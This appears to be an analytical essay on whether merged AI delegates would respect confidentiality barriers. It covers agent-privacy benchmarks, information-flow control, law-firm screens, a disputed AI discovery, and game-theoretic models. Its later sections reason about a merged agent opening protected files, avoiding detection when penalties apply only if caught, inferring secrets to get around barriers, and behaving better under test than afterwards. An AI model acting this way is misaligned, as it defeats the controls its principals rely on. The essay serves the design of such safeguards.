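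A well-placed check can protect information without making an agent much less useful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), customer-service agents looked up shoppers' accounts in a retail benchmark where two customers matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked the customer's data. Showing the agents every match reduced both errors. The researchers then changed the search to take the user's street and check it on the server before the agent saw anything. If users told the truth, neither error could happen, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

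The check would not stop a liar who knew the other customer's street, so the researchers say a real shop would also need to confirm who the user is. A coalition would have the same problem with any delegate that could impersonate another.

Information-flow control applies this idea to everything an agent reads. Each piece of information carries a label listing who may see it. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the agent may send information through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who reads the channel is on the list. The paper's system, FIDES, combines the labels of everything the agent has seen and checks each later action against the result, according to *SPA* (2026).

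If S₁, …, Sₙ are the sets of people who may see each item the agent has read, and R is the set of people who will read its message, the rule is

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

Suppose one agent handles the sale of a flat for both sides. Only the seller may see the seller's lowest price, and only the buyer may see the buyer's highest. No recipient may see both prices, so once the agent has read both, it can't send a message to anyone, even to announce a deal. Ann was in the same position once she had read two clients' files.

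To make the agent useful, someone has to approve an exception, much as a compliance department approves a wall-crossing. Even a narrow exception may reveal a lot. Suppose the seller would accept as little as 300,000, the buyer would pay up to 340,000, and the agent may announce only the midpoint, 320,000. A seller who knows the figure is the midpoint can work out the buyer's limit exactly.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes that the owner of the data should set the maximum access any agent can have. Whoever builds the agent could reduce that access but never increase it, and a checkpoint outside the model would enforce both rules. This would suit a coalition well, because a principal could set a limit that the other members couldn't relax. The principal would still have to state the limit accurately, and it's hard to predict which facts an agent will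 need.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a similar approach to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people through different messaging channels. Because all the conversations share one memory, health details from a private chat could appear in a reply to a manager's question about scheduling. The researchers split the assistant into four isolated agents that share no files. The agents communicate only through one tool, which checks each request and reply, so a work agent can learn that its user is busy but not why.

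Code can easily decide which agent may contact which, but it can't easily tell whether "she's at the clinic until noon" gives a reason for an absence. The OpenClaw design therefore asks another language model to judge the wording. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also combines instructions the agent should follow with code the agent cannot influence, and uses a language model to compare proposed messages with protected records. The paper describes the code as a guarantee of confidentiality, but for subtle wording that guarantee can be only as good as the checking model's judgment.

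Such filters can still be worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues tested two filters that check what a shared agent passes on. Both reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, a better result than any model achieved by separating the agents. The better filter also reduced the share of necessary facts passed on from 97% to 78%.

### What gets past the lock

An agent can obey every rule about messages and still reveal a secret through its choices. If it reads a confidential file and then cancels a meeting, anyone who knows about the meeting may guess what the file contained. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's guarantee does not cover this kind of leak, because FIDES tracks where data goes but not how the data affects what the agent does next. Darwell's order to stop buying Patrick shares would have passed such a check, since it contained nothing from a confidential file.

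*AgentTell* (2026) measured how much agents that use a web browser leak secrets about the user through their behaviour. The agents did an ordinary task and then reached a step designed to test for such leaks. The average leakage score was 70.7 when the ordinary task had required the secret and 32.0 when it had not. With GPT-5.6, the score for the user's occupation was 100 after a question about the user's job title, but 44.4 after a question about renewing a professional registration.

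The agents' notes explain much of this difference. The agents wrote down the secret in 93.3% of sessions where the first task required it, and in 25.5% of the others. Once it was in their notes, they leaked it more than 80% of the time, whether or not the task had required writing it down. Deleting an agent's notes between tasks, or starting a new copy, therefore seems a simple precaution. A delegate without notes would be less useful to its principal, but only copies that deal with the coalition would have to work without them.

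An agent can infer a secret that no single file contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested whether agents disclose sensitive connections that they have pieced together from separate conversations. For instance, an agent might learn in one conversation that its user has taken every Thursday off, and in another that the user asked about parking near a cancer clinic. Across six memory systems, agents disclosed such connections in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases while doing ordinary tasks, and in 22.9% when they could see the full history, so giving the agent less to remember seems to help. A rule based on labels would have trouble preventing these disclosures because nobody has labelled the connection.

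An agent can also fail its client without revealing anything. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that keep a seller's lowest price secret but give in when a buyer sets a false deadline. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines a leak as anything that lets the other side infer the client's private information, so a series of quick concessions could count. Searching only for the secret's exact wording would miss these failures.

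Agents with separate memories may still share a computer. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined a program that people use to run language models on their own machines. When two clients logged in separately to the same server, one restored the other's saved session in all 200 attempts. The login identified each client but did not keep their sessions apart.

The same researchers also examined a subtler route that needs no saved session. To save time, a server may keep its work on the opening words of a recent request and reuse it when another request starts the same way. A client who gets an unusually fast reply can guess that someone else has already sent those words. An operator can prevent both problems by giving each principal a separate server process, but a coalition would then lose some of the savings from sharing equipment. The result applies to one consumer program, so it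 doesn't show that large commercial services have the same fault.

### AI tools and screened lawyers

Law firms already have a small version of this problem when colleagues on opposite sides of an ethical screen use the same AI tool. The American Bar Association addressed it in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Some tools learn from what users type, so if a lawyer enters one client's secrets, the tool might later reveal them to a colleague whom the screen should keep out, or to one who uses them for another client without realising where they came from.

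The opinion tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a self-learning tool, and says that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. This is stricter than the practice at banks such as Citigroup.

A tool can cause a similar leak without learning anything if it searches a collection of documents before answering, as many assistants do. *PrivacyBench* (2025) found that the search step retrieved documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time, leaving the language model to withhold them. Without extra instructions, the models revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations designed to draw one out. When the question was direct, the rates ranged from 6.3% for GPT-5 Nano to 26.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

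A law firm could avoid most of this risk by applying the screen before the search, so that the tool searches only files that the lawyer using it may open. A court applying Lord Millett's test would probably want to know which files the firm's AI tools could search. After these results, the court would find it hard to accept a promise that the tool had been instructed not to reveal confidential information.

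An operator can quickly remove a document from a search index. Removing what a model has learned from the document is harder, because the model does not store that information in any single place. The operator may have to go back to an earlier version of the model. A delegate trained on its principal's files would therefore be more like Attwood than like his floppy disks.

### The Copenhagen dispute

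On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI agents had made a biological discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours and narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA to 20 candidates. One candidate, whose function is still unknown, was found in viruses that infect bacteria and came with a long series of repeated DNA segments resembling part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

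Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the system. The New York Times reported his doubts in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish summary of that article, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, says his team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three years. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his team's work.

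CNN covered the story in October in Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarises what Mestre told CNN. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". But he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing scientific knowledge and human guidance had played a larger part than Anthropic suggested.

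Information from Mestre's account could have contributed to the discovery in two main ways. Anthropic could have trained Claude on his conversations, or its biologists could have read them and steered the search. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. It also said that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system.

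Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in Anthropic's *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts from the search show Claude examining the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats. They trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

This evidence makes an innocent explanation more believable. If Claude can spot repeated DNA in general, it didn't need Mestre's drafts to spot this case, and scientists who search similar data often find the same thing independently. But the evidence doesn't exclude a leak, because a model that had learned from the drafts might also examine the DNA and remark on the repeats, producing a transcript that could look much the same. The transcripts are better evidence against the simpler possibility that someone pasted his work into the session.

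No outsider can compare the two bodies of work while Mestre's remains unpublished, and Anthropic holds the records that could settle the matter, including the list of what it trained Claude on and the logs of who opened users' conversations. Mestre's position therefore resembles Prince Jefri's. But putting the burden of proof on an AI company, as the House of Lords did with KPMG, would be harder, because any of the company's millions of users might have unpublished work that resembles a later discovery. The public evidence for a leak is weak, but a user with a stronger case might have no better way to prove it.

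Principals could prepare for such a dispute before sharing secrets with a coalition. For example, they could plant a few invented facts in a delegate's private files and later ask the other delegates questions that only someone who had seen those facts could answer. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but a wrong answer would be much weaker evidence against one, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. The principals would therefore also need an independent inspector who could examine training records and access logs. They would have to arrange this before sharing anything, while they could still refuse to join.

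## When would delegates gain by merging in part, and would the merged agent respect the barrier?

A principal can have its delegate stay out of a coalition, merge fully and hand over everything it knows, or merge in part and keep some of the principal's secrets behind a barrier. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these options, so the simple one below is an inference and uses invented numbers.

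G is what the principal gains from joint operations, and I is the further gain if the members also pool their secrets. L is what the principal loses if the other members learn those secrets, c is the cost of the barrier, and p is the chance that it leaks.

| Choice | Payoff to the principal |
|---|---|
| Stay apart | 0 |
| Merge fully | G + I − L |
| Merge in part | G − c − pL |

If G = 10, I = 6, L = 40 and c = 2, full merger gives the principal −24, which is worse than staying apart. Partial merger gives 8 − 40p, so it beats staying apart only if p, the chance of a leak, is below 20%.

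That 20% has to cover the whole life of the coalition. If it lasts ten periods, with the same independent chance q of a leak in each, then

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ < 0.20,

and q has to stay below about 2.2%. A secret that soon expires, like Toll's takeover bid, is easier to protect because the barrier has to hold for only one period. The lowest price a principal would ever accept may need protection for years. The leaks that Gupta and colleagues measured suggest that a principal with these payoffs should not rely on instructions alone.

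Full merger does better when the secrets are less dangerous. With a 10% chance of a leak and the other numbers unchanged, the payoffs are:

| Loss if the secrets get out (L) | Merge fully | Merge in part | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7.5 | Merge fully |
| 12 | 4 | 6.8 | Merge in part |
| 40 | −24 | 4 | Merge in part |
| 100 | −84 | −2 | Stay apart |

Partial merger is better than full merger when L exceeds (I + c) / (1 − p), which is about 8.9 here, and it yields a net gain only while L is below (G − c) / p, which is 80. A leakier barrier (a higher p) narrows this range from both ends. Once p reaches (G − c) / (G + I), or 50% with these numbers, partial merger is never the best choice.

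A principal doesn't have to treat all secrets alike, and in practice the choice may often be about which ones to protect. Once there is a barrier, sharing one more secret is worthwhile if the gain from pooling it exceeds (1 − p) times the harm it would do. A delegate selling a flat could tell the coalition which days its principal is free for viewings but withhold the lowest price the principal would accept.

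The comparison leaves out the case where a delegate stays apart while others merge. That delegate might face a stronger rival, which would push its payoff below zero. If staying out gave the principal a payoff of −5, partial merger would be worth accepting as long as the chance of a leak was no more than 32.5%. A powerful coalition could therefore get principals to accept a poor barrier by making outsiders worse off.

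### What a team can do without pooling its secrets

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the economic theory of teams. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Nobody in a team has a reason to lie, so economists can concentrate on who should know what and who should decide what.

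*Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies one arrangement in which a resource manager knows everything, while the manager of each production process makes local decisions using only local information. This resembles a bank with an above-the-wall function, except that the managers all want the same thing.

A small example shows how much a team loses because of a barrier. A coalition wants to open a café, either beside a factory or in the town centre. The factory site is worth 10 if the factory stays open and nothing if it closes, and the town centre is worth 6 either way. The members think there is a 50% chance that the factory will close. Alice, one of the principals, works at the factory and has told her delegate in confidence whether it will close.

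Without her secret, the coalition should choose the town centre and earn 6, since the factory site is worth 5 on average. If it knew the secret, it would choose the factory site when the factory was staying open and the town centre when it was closing, for an average of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. The barrier therefore lowers the team's average earnings by 2.

The coalition might avoid this problem by letting Alice's delegate choose the site, since the delegate would use the secret without sending it to anyone. But members who know why it is choosing can infer the secret from the site it picks, and Alice might lose her job if her employer's plans got out.

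Team theory also assumes shared beliefs, which delegates may not have. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai described two AIs that find a locked safe. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to either AI, and trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own and expect 2.7. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone, so both AIs would refuse that merger.

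A partial merger could let each AI act on its own belief. But at least one of these beliefs must be wrong, so the cautious merged agent may have better judgment.

### How a joint decision gives secrets away

Cryptographers have found ways for people to reach a joint answer without showing each other their private information. Bert den Boer's *More Efficient Match-Making and Satisfiability* (1990) describes one that needs only five playing cards. It lets Alice and Bob find out whether they have a mutual interest without either having to admit it first and risk an embarrassing refusal.

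Alice and Bob each take a heart and a spade, and a third spade lies face down on the table. Bob puts his cards face down on top of it, with the heart uppermost if his answer is yes. Alice puts hers face down underneath, with the heart at the bottom if her answer is yes. They take turns cutting the stack until neither knows where it began, then lay the cards face up in a circle. If both said yes, the hearts are next to each other. The other three combinations of answers all produce the same circle, with the hearts apart, so the cards don't show who said no.

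This reveals only the result, but a player who said yes inevitably learns the other's answer from it, as Ruangwises and Itoh (2018) explain in *AND Protocols Using Only Uniform Shuffles*. If Alice said yes and the hearts are apart, Bob must have said no. If Alice said no, she learns nothing about Bob's answer, because the hearts would have been apart whatever he said.

A coalition has the same problem if it approves a project only when two delegates both place a high private value on it. If the project is refused, a delegate who valued it highly learns that the other's value is low. Restricting access to files cannot prevent this. *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2012) makes the general point that even a fully secure joint computation leaks private information through its result, and that the leak can be large and hard to describe.

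A refusal reveals less about each member's value in a larger coalition. Suppose all members must agree and each has a 90% chance of a high value. In a coalition of two, a high-value member can infer from a refusal that the other's value is low. In a coalition of ten, a refusal raises the chance that any particular colleague has a low value only from 10% to about 16%. An approval, however, reveals that all ten values are high.

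The coalition could also refuse some good projects at random. Suppose two members are each equally likely to have a high or low value, and the coalition refuses a fifth of the projects it should approve. After a refusal, a member with a high value would still be 83% sure that the other's was low. That seems too little added privacy to justify giving up one good project in five.

Repeated decisions can reveal far more than a single one. If the other members know that a seller's lowest price is between 280,000 and 320,000, each yes or no to a proposed price can halve the range, so five answers are enough to find the price to within 1,250.

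The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this kind of leak "composition", because the secret emerges only when two or more responses are combined. According to the survey, controls on individual steps address composition less than any other privacy problem. A filter that approved each of the seller's five answers separately would miss the leak.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests two defences for groups of agents that each hold part of a sensitive fact. In one, an agent considers what the person asking might be trying to work out. This reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably worse at answering harmless questions. In the other, the agents consult each other before answering, which gave a better balance between preventing leaks and answering harmless questions. For delegates with different principals, though, those consultations would themselves cross a barrier,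 so the coalition would need to restrict what the delegates could tell each other.

### Why the merged agent would want to look

If a merged agent chooses the café's site and can open a file containing Alice's secret, opening it raises the expected value of the agent's choice from 6 to 8. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent acting alone. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds similar arguments in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

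The idea is that an agent that looks first can choose the best action for each thing it might find, while an agent that doesn't look has to choose one action for every case. Let f(j, k) be what action j contributes to expected utility in the case where the evidence turns out to be k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

In the café example, the left side is 5 + 3 = 8 and the right side is the larger of 5 + 0 and 3 + 3, which is 6. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the evidence shows, in which case the agent would gain nothing from Alice's file.

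Good also applied his argument to information that an agent already has. Consulting a record counts as an observation, so an agent should consult it whenever doing so takes almost no effort. The same argument applies to a merged agent that has a principal's secrets unread in its storage.

The agent may still open the file even though the compromise objective includes Alice's utility, because it includes everyone else's too. Suppose the coalition has ten equally weighted members, each gains 2 from a better site, and Alice loses 15 when the others work out her secret. Opening the file then raises total utility by 10 × 2 − 15 = 5, so the agent opens it and Alice ends up 13 worse off. This is the kind of trade-off the founders asked it to make.

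The delegate that holds the secret may also want to share it. If Alice's delegate has adopted the compromise objective, it wants the coalition to choose the right site as much as the other delegates do, so delegates on both sides of the barrier favour a leak. Citigroup's takeover advisers, by contrast, stood to lose a client and a success fee if they leaked. The coalition could leave Alice's delegate loyal to her alone and merge only its operations, but that delegate would then have to bargain with the others, who could not be sure it was telling the truth.

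Founders who want a single shared goal could write the barrier into it. For example, the agent could maximise

Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ − λB,

where B is 1 if the agent uses protected information and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by crossing the barrier. In Alice's case the weighted gain is 5 / 10 = 0.5, but another secret might be worth much more, so a flat ban looks safer than a fixed penalty. If the penalty applies only when someone catches the agent, and that happens a quarter of the time, it must be four times as large. The agent would also have a reason to avoid getting caught.

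Defining B is harder than choosing λ. The agent might notice, without opening Alice's file, that her delegate has started asking about jobs in other towns. If B counts that as using protected information, the agent may have to ignore much ordinary evidence. If it doesn't, the agent can get around the barrier by guessing what the file says.

The other option is to enforce the barrier from outside, with locks that the agent can't open, though the agent would still have a motive to get past them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) offers a way to predict which facts an agent would benefit from knowing. A designer draws a diagram of what affects what, then picks a fact that the agent's decision can't change and checks whether, given everything the agent already sees, knowing that fact would help it predict the payoffs its decision can change.

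Whether the factory will close passes that test, but Alice's medical history probably doesn't. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if the diagram rules a fact out under a test of this kind, the fact is worthless to the agent in every situation that fits the diagram. Otherwise, the fact has value in at least some of those situations.

According to the 2019 work, an agent that would benefit from a fact it can't see may infer it from what it can see. It may also find a way to observe the fact directly if the designer's diagram only approximates reality, for example by leaving out a faulty lock. The safest course may be to remove the motive. If the coalition waited for the factory's public announcement before choosing a site, it would gain nothing from Alice's file.

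### When ignorance pays

Good's argument assumes that looking takes no money or effort and doesn't change how anyone else behaves. The second assumption often fails when other people are involved. For example, two farms might bring apples to the same market, where the price per crate is 12 minus the total number of crates. If neither can see what the other is bringing, each brings 4 crates, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

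If the second farm can see the first farm's load before choosing its own, and the first farm knows this, the first farm brings 6 crates because it can predict that the second will respond with only 3. The price falls to 3, so the first farm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second farm would have earned more if it had been unable to see the first farm's load.

In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) use the same kind of case, in which moving first is an advantage, to introduce how information can do harm. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that almost any result is possible: information can help both players, help only the player who receives it, help only the other, or hurt both. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes an example with two teams in which more information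 makes every decision-maker worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Good's general conclusion and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions.

These exceptions support barriers less than they might seem to. The second farm lost because its rival knew that it could look. If the second farm had looked in secret, the first would still have brought 4 crates and the second would still have earned 16. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) similarly argues that studies that find information harmful usually compare two different games, and that in a proper comparison, a player who alone becomes better informed can't end up worse off in equilibrium.

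A coalition that bargains with outsiders might want them to be able to check that its negotiator doesn't know a principal's lowest price. It wouldn't have this reason to respect a barrier that outsiders can't see.

Ignorance can also help inside a team. Blanes i Vidal and Möller, in *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, study members who share a goal but must each put effort into whatever project they choose. A member with bad news about the favoured project may keep quiet to avoid discouraging the others. This silence can benefit the team, though members have a stronger incentive to conceal bad news than is good for it. The result may matter little for software that doesn't get discouraged, but it could apply where human principals do some of the work.

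Dai's 2008 post contains a different reason for an agent to disregard what it knows. One AI wants at least 60% of the reachable universe turned into paperclips, another wants the same share turned into staples, and neither cares about anything else. They can't both succeed, but they could avoid a war by building an agent that gives each goal about an even chance. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly likelier to succeed, so the AI with the harder goal would never agree to build it.

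An agent that honours the bargain has to keep to the even odds after it learns which goal is easier. Dai concluded that the standard idea of rationality may not suit an agent that represents a group. If he is right, a barrier written into the agent's objective would be less odd, because the founders' bargain may already require the agent to ignore some information. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility, which this agent would not quite do.

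### The costs that come back

Dai expected a single check of the merged agent to replace continuing supervision. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he listed the costs a company could avoid if all its workers were AIs with the chief executive's goals. These included monitoring and auditing, trades lost because one side knows more than the other, and the expense of proving things others can't see. He thought such companies could grow much larger than today's.

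A barrier brings back many of these problems. It deliberately keeps some members from knowing what others know, so a delegate that says its principal can't afford a project may have to prove it without showing the accounts. Someone also has to keep checking that the barrier works.

Dai might reply that the founders could check the barrier when they check the objective. That would work only if the set of secrets were fixed and the program never changed. Principals will keep telling their delegates new things, and the coalition may add tools and members. BT's barrier failed when a new feature in its meeting software gave staff access to recordings, which no inspection of the original system would have caught.

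Continuing inspection can easily use up the gains. Suppose building the barrier uses up 2 units of value and inspecting it uses up 0.5 in each of ten periods. Inspection raises the total from 2 to 7. With G = 10 and L = 40, the highest acceptable chance of a leak over the coalition's life falls from 20% to 7.5%. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a leak by more than 12.5 percentage points.

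Cryptographers face a similar trade-off. In 2012, methods that fully protected two parties against cheating by each other were several orders of magnitude slower than methods that assumed both would follow the rules. That year, Huang and his colleagues described a method that ran almost as fast as the second kind but allowed a cheating party to learn one extra bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Whether that leak is acceptable depends on the question. A buyer, for example, might only want to know whether the seller would take 300,000.

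### Sharing a secret on conditions

A barrier is meant to keep other members from learning a secret. A delegate could instead disclose the secret, but only to members that have bound themselves not to misuse it. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) develop this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

In their main example, two countries are close to war over territory. The first country proposes a split, and the second can accept it or fight. The first doesn't know how strong the second's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little to satisfy a strong opponent, and a strong opponent goes to war. The second country could let inspectors in to confirm its strength, but they would also discover the weak point in its defences, which the first country could attack. So it keeps them out, and the two fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

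Conditional disclosure can avoid this problem. Each side delegates its decisions to a program that can examine the other side's program. The second country's program reveals its secrets only if the first country's program will carry out an agreed settlement, which can include leaving the weak point alone. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such arrangements can support any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each side does at least as well as it could if the others jointly punished it.

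Each program could wait forever for the other's decision. To prevent this, the programs have a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, and a shared random signal makes them do so at the same moment. This leaves them slightly open to exploitation.

Another difficulty is that a program's code may contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. The researchers suggest keeping the secrets separate from the code, or putting copies of the agents in a sealed box. The copies could read each other's code in full but report only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

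For a coalition, this would mean pooling the secrets and relying on the commitment to prevent the harm. If the commitment also costs 2 and has a chance r of failing, the principal's payoff with the earlier numbers is 14 − 40r, compared with 8 − 40p behind a barrier. Conditional disclosure therefore gives the higher payoff as long as the commitment's chance of failing is less than 15 percentage points above the barrier's.

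That calculation overstates the value of commitments, because it assumes that a commitment that is kept prevents all the harm. A commitment covers only the misuses somebody anticipated, while a barrier also protects against others. Alice might mind her colleagues knowing her secret even if they never acted on it. The commitment would also have to remain binding after the coalition ended.

Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities their model requires. One obstacle is proving that the code an agent shows to others is the code that controls it. More capable AI doesn't automatically solve that problem. Until someone solves it, a barrier that an outsider can inspect seems more practical for protecting the most damaging secrets.

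### Where the comparison with firms is weakest

One objection to using firms as a precedent is that their staff have private motives, whereas a delegate may want nothing for itself. Traders want bonuses, for example, and brokers do favours for good customers. If delegates have no such motives, leaks like those at Mizuho, where traders seem to have been trying to please hedge funds, should be rarer among them.

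In the worst cases, however, the firm gained as well, and a merged agent would have the firm's motive. Private motives also lead people to keep secrets. Darwell avoided asking about Patrick to protect his own job, and UnitedHealth's staff might have resigned rather than share customers' data. An agent that cared only about the compromise objective would have no career or conscience to make it refuse. The objection probably affects the kind of leaks to expect more than the number, with fewer favours to friends and more leaks that benefit the whole coalition.

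A second difference is that firms answer to regulators and courts, while a coalition of delegates might not. The record of firms is therefore too encouraging a guide to how well a barrier would hold in such a coalition. Currency dealers stopped sharing information with their sister funds only after the SEC tightened its enforcement, and an unsupervised coalition would be more like the dealers before that change.

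This problem looks manageable for the near future, since the delegates' operators will be people and companies that courts can hold responsible. It would get worse if coalitions kept merging. Dai asked in his original post who would act as the trusted third party once only two groups of merged minds were left, and barrier inspectors would be equally scarce at that point.

The best reason to expect delegates to respect the barrier better than bankers do is that operators can log what delegates read and compare their behaviour with and without a secret. But Di Giovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network's commitments may be buried in its parameters, so agents from different developers might not be able to understand each other's commitments without help. An agent might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

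More capable agents may also need fewer clues to infer a secret. Haselmann and colleagues suspected that traders at German banks could learn about a borrower from a change in their trading limits. A more capable agent might learn as much from a delay of a few seconds or an unusual choice of words. But a more capable delegate would also be better at keeping a secret, because it could better predict what others will infer, so it is hard to say which side would gain more.

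A yes-or-no decision can divide the possibilities into only two groups, so ten such decisions can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, however intelligent the observer is. Timing and wording can carry more information unless the coalition fixes them too. A coalition whose members are likely to become much more capable should therefore limit how much information crosses the barrier, rather than rely on anyone failing to understand it. These limits would also block some useful cooperation, and if they reduced G enough, the delegates would do better to stay apart.
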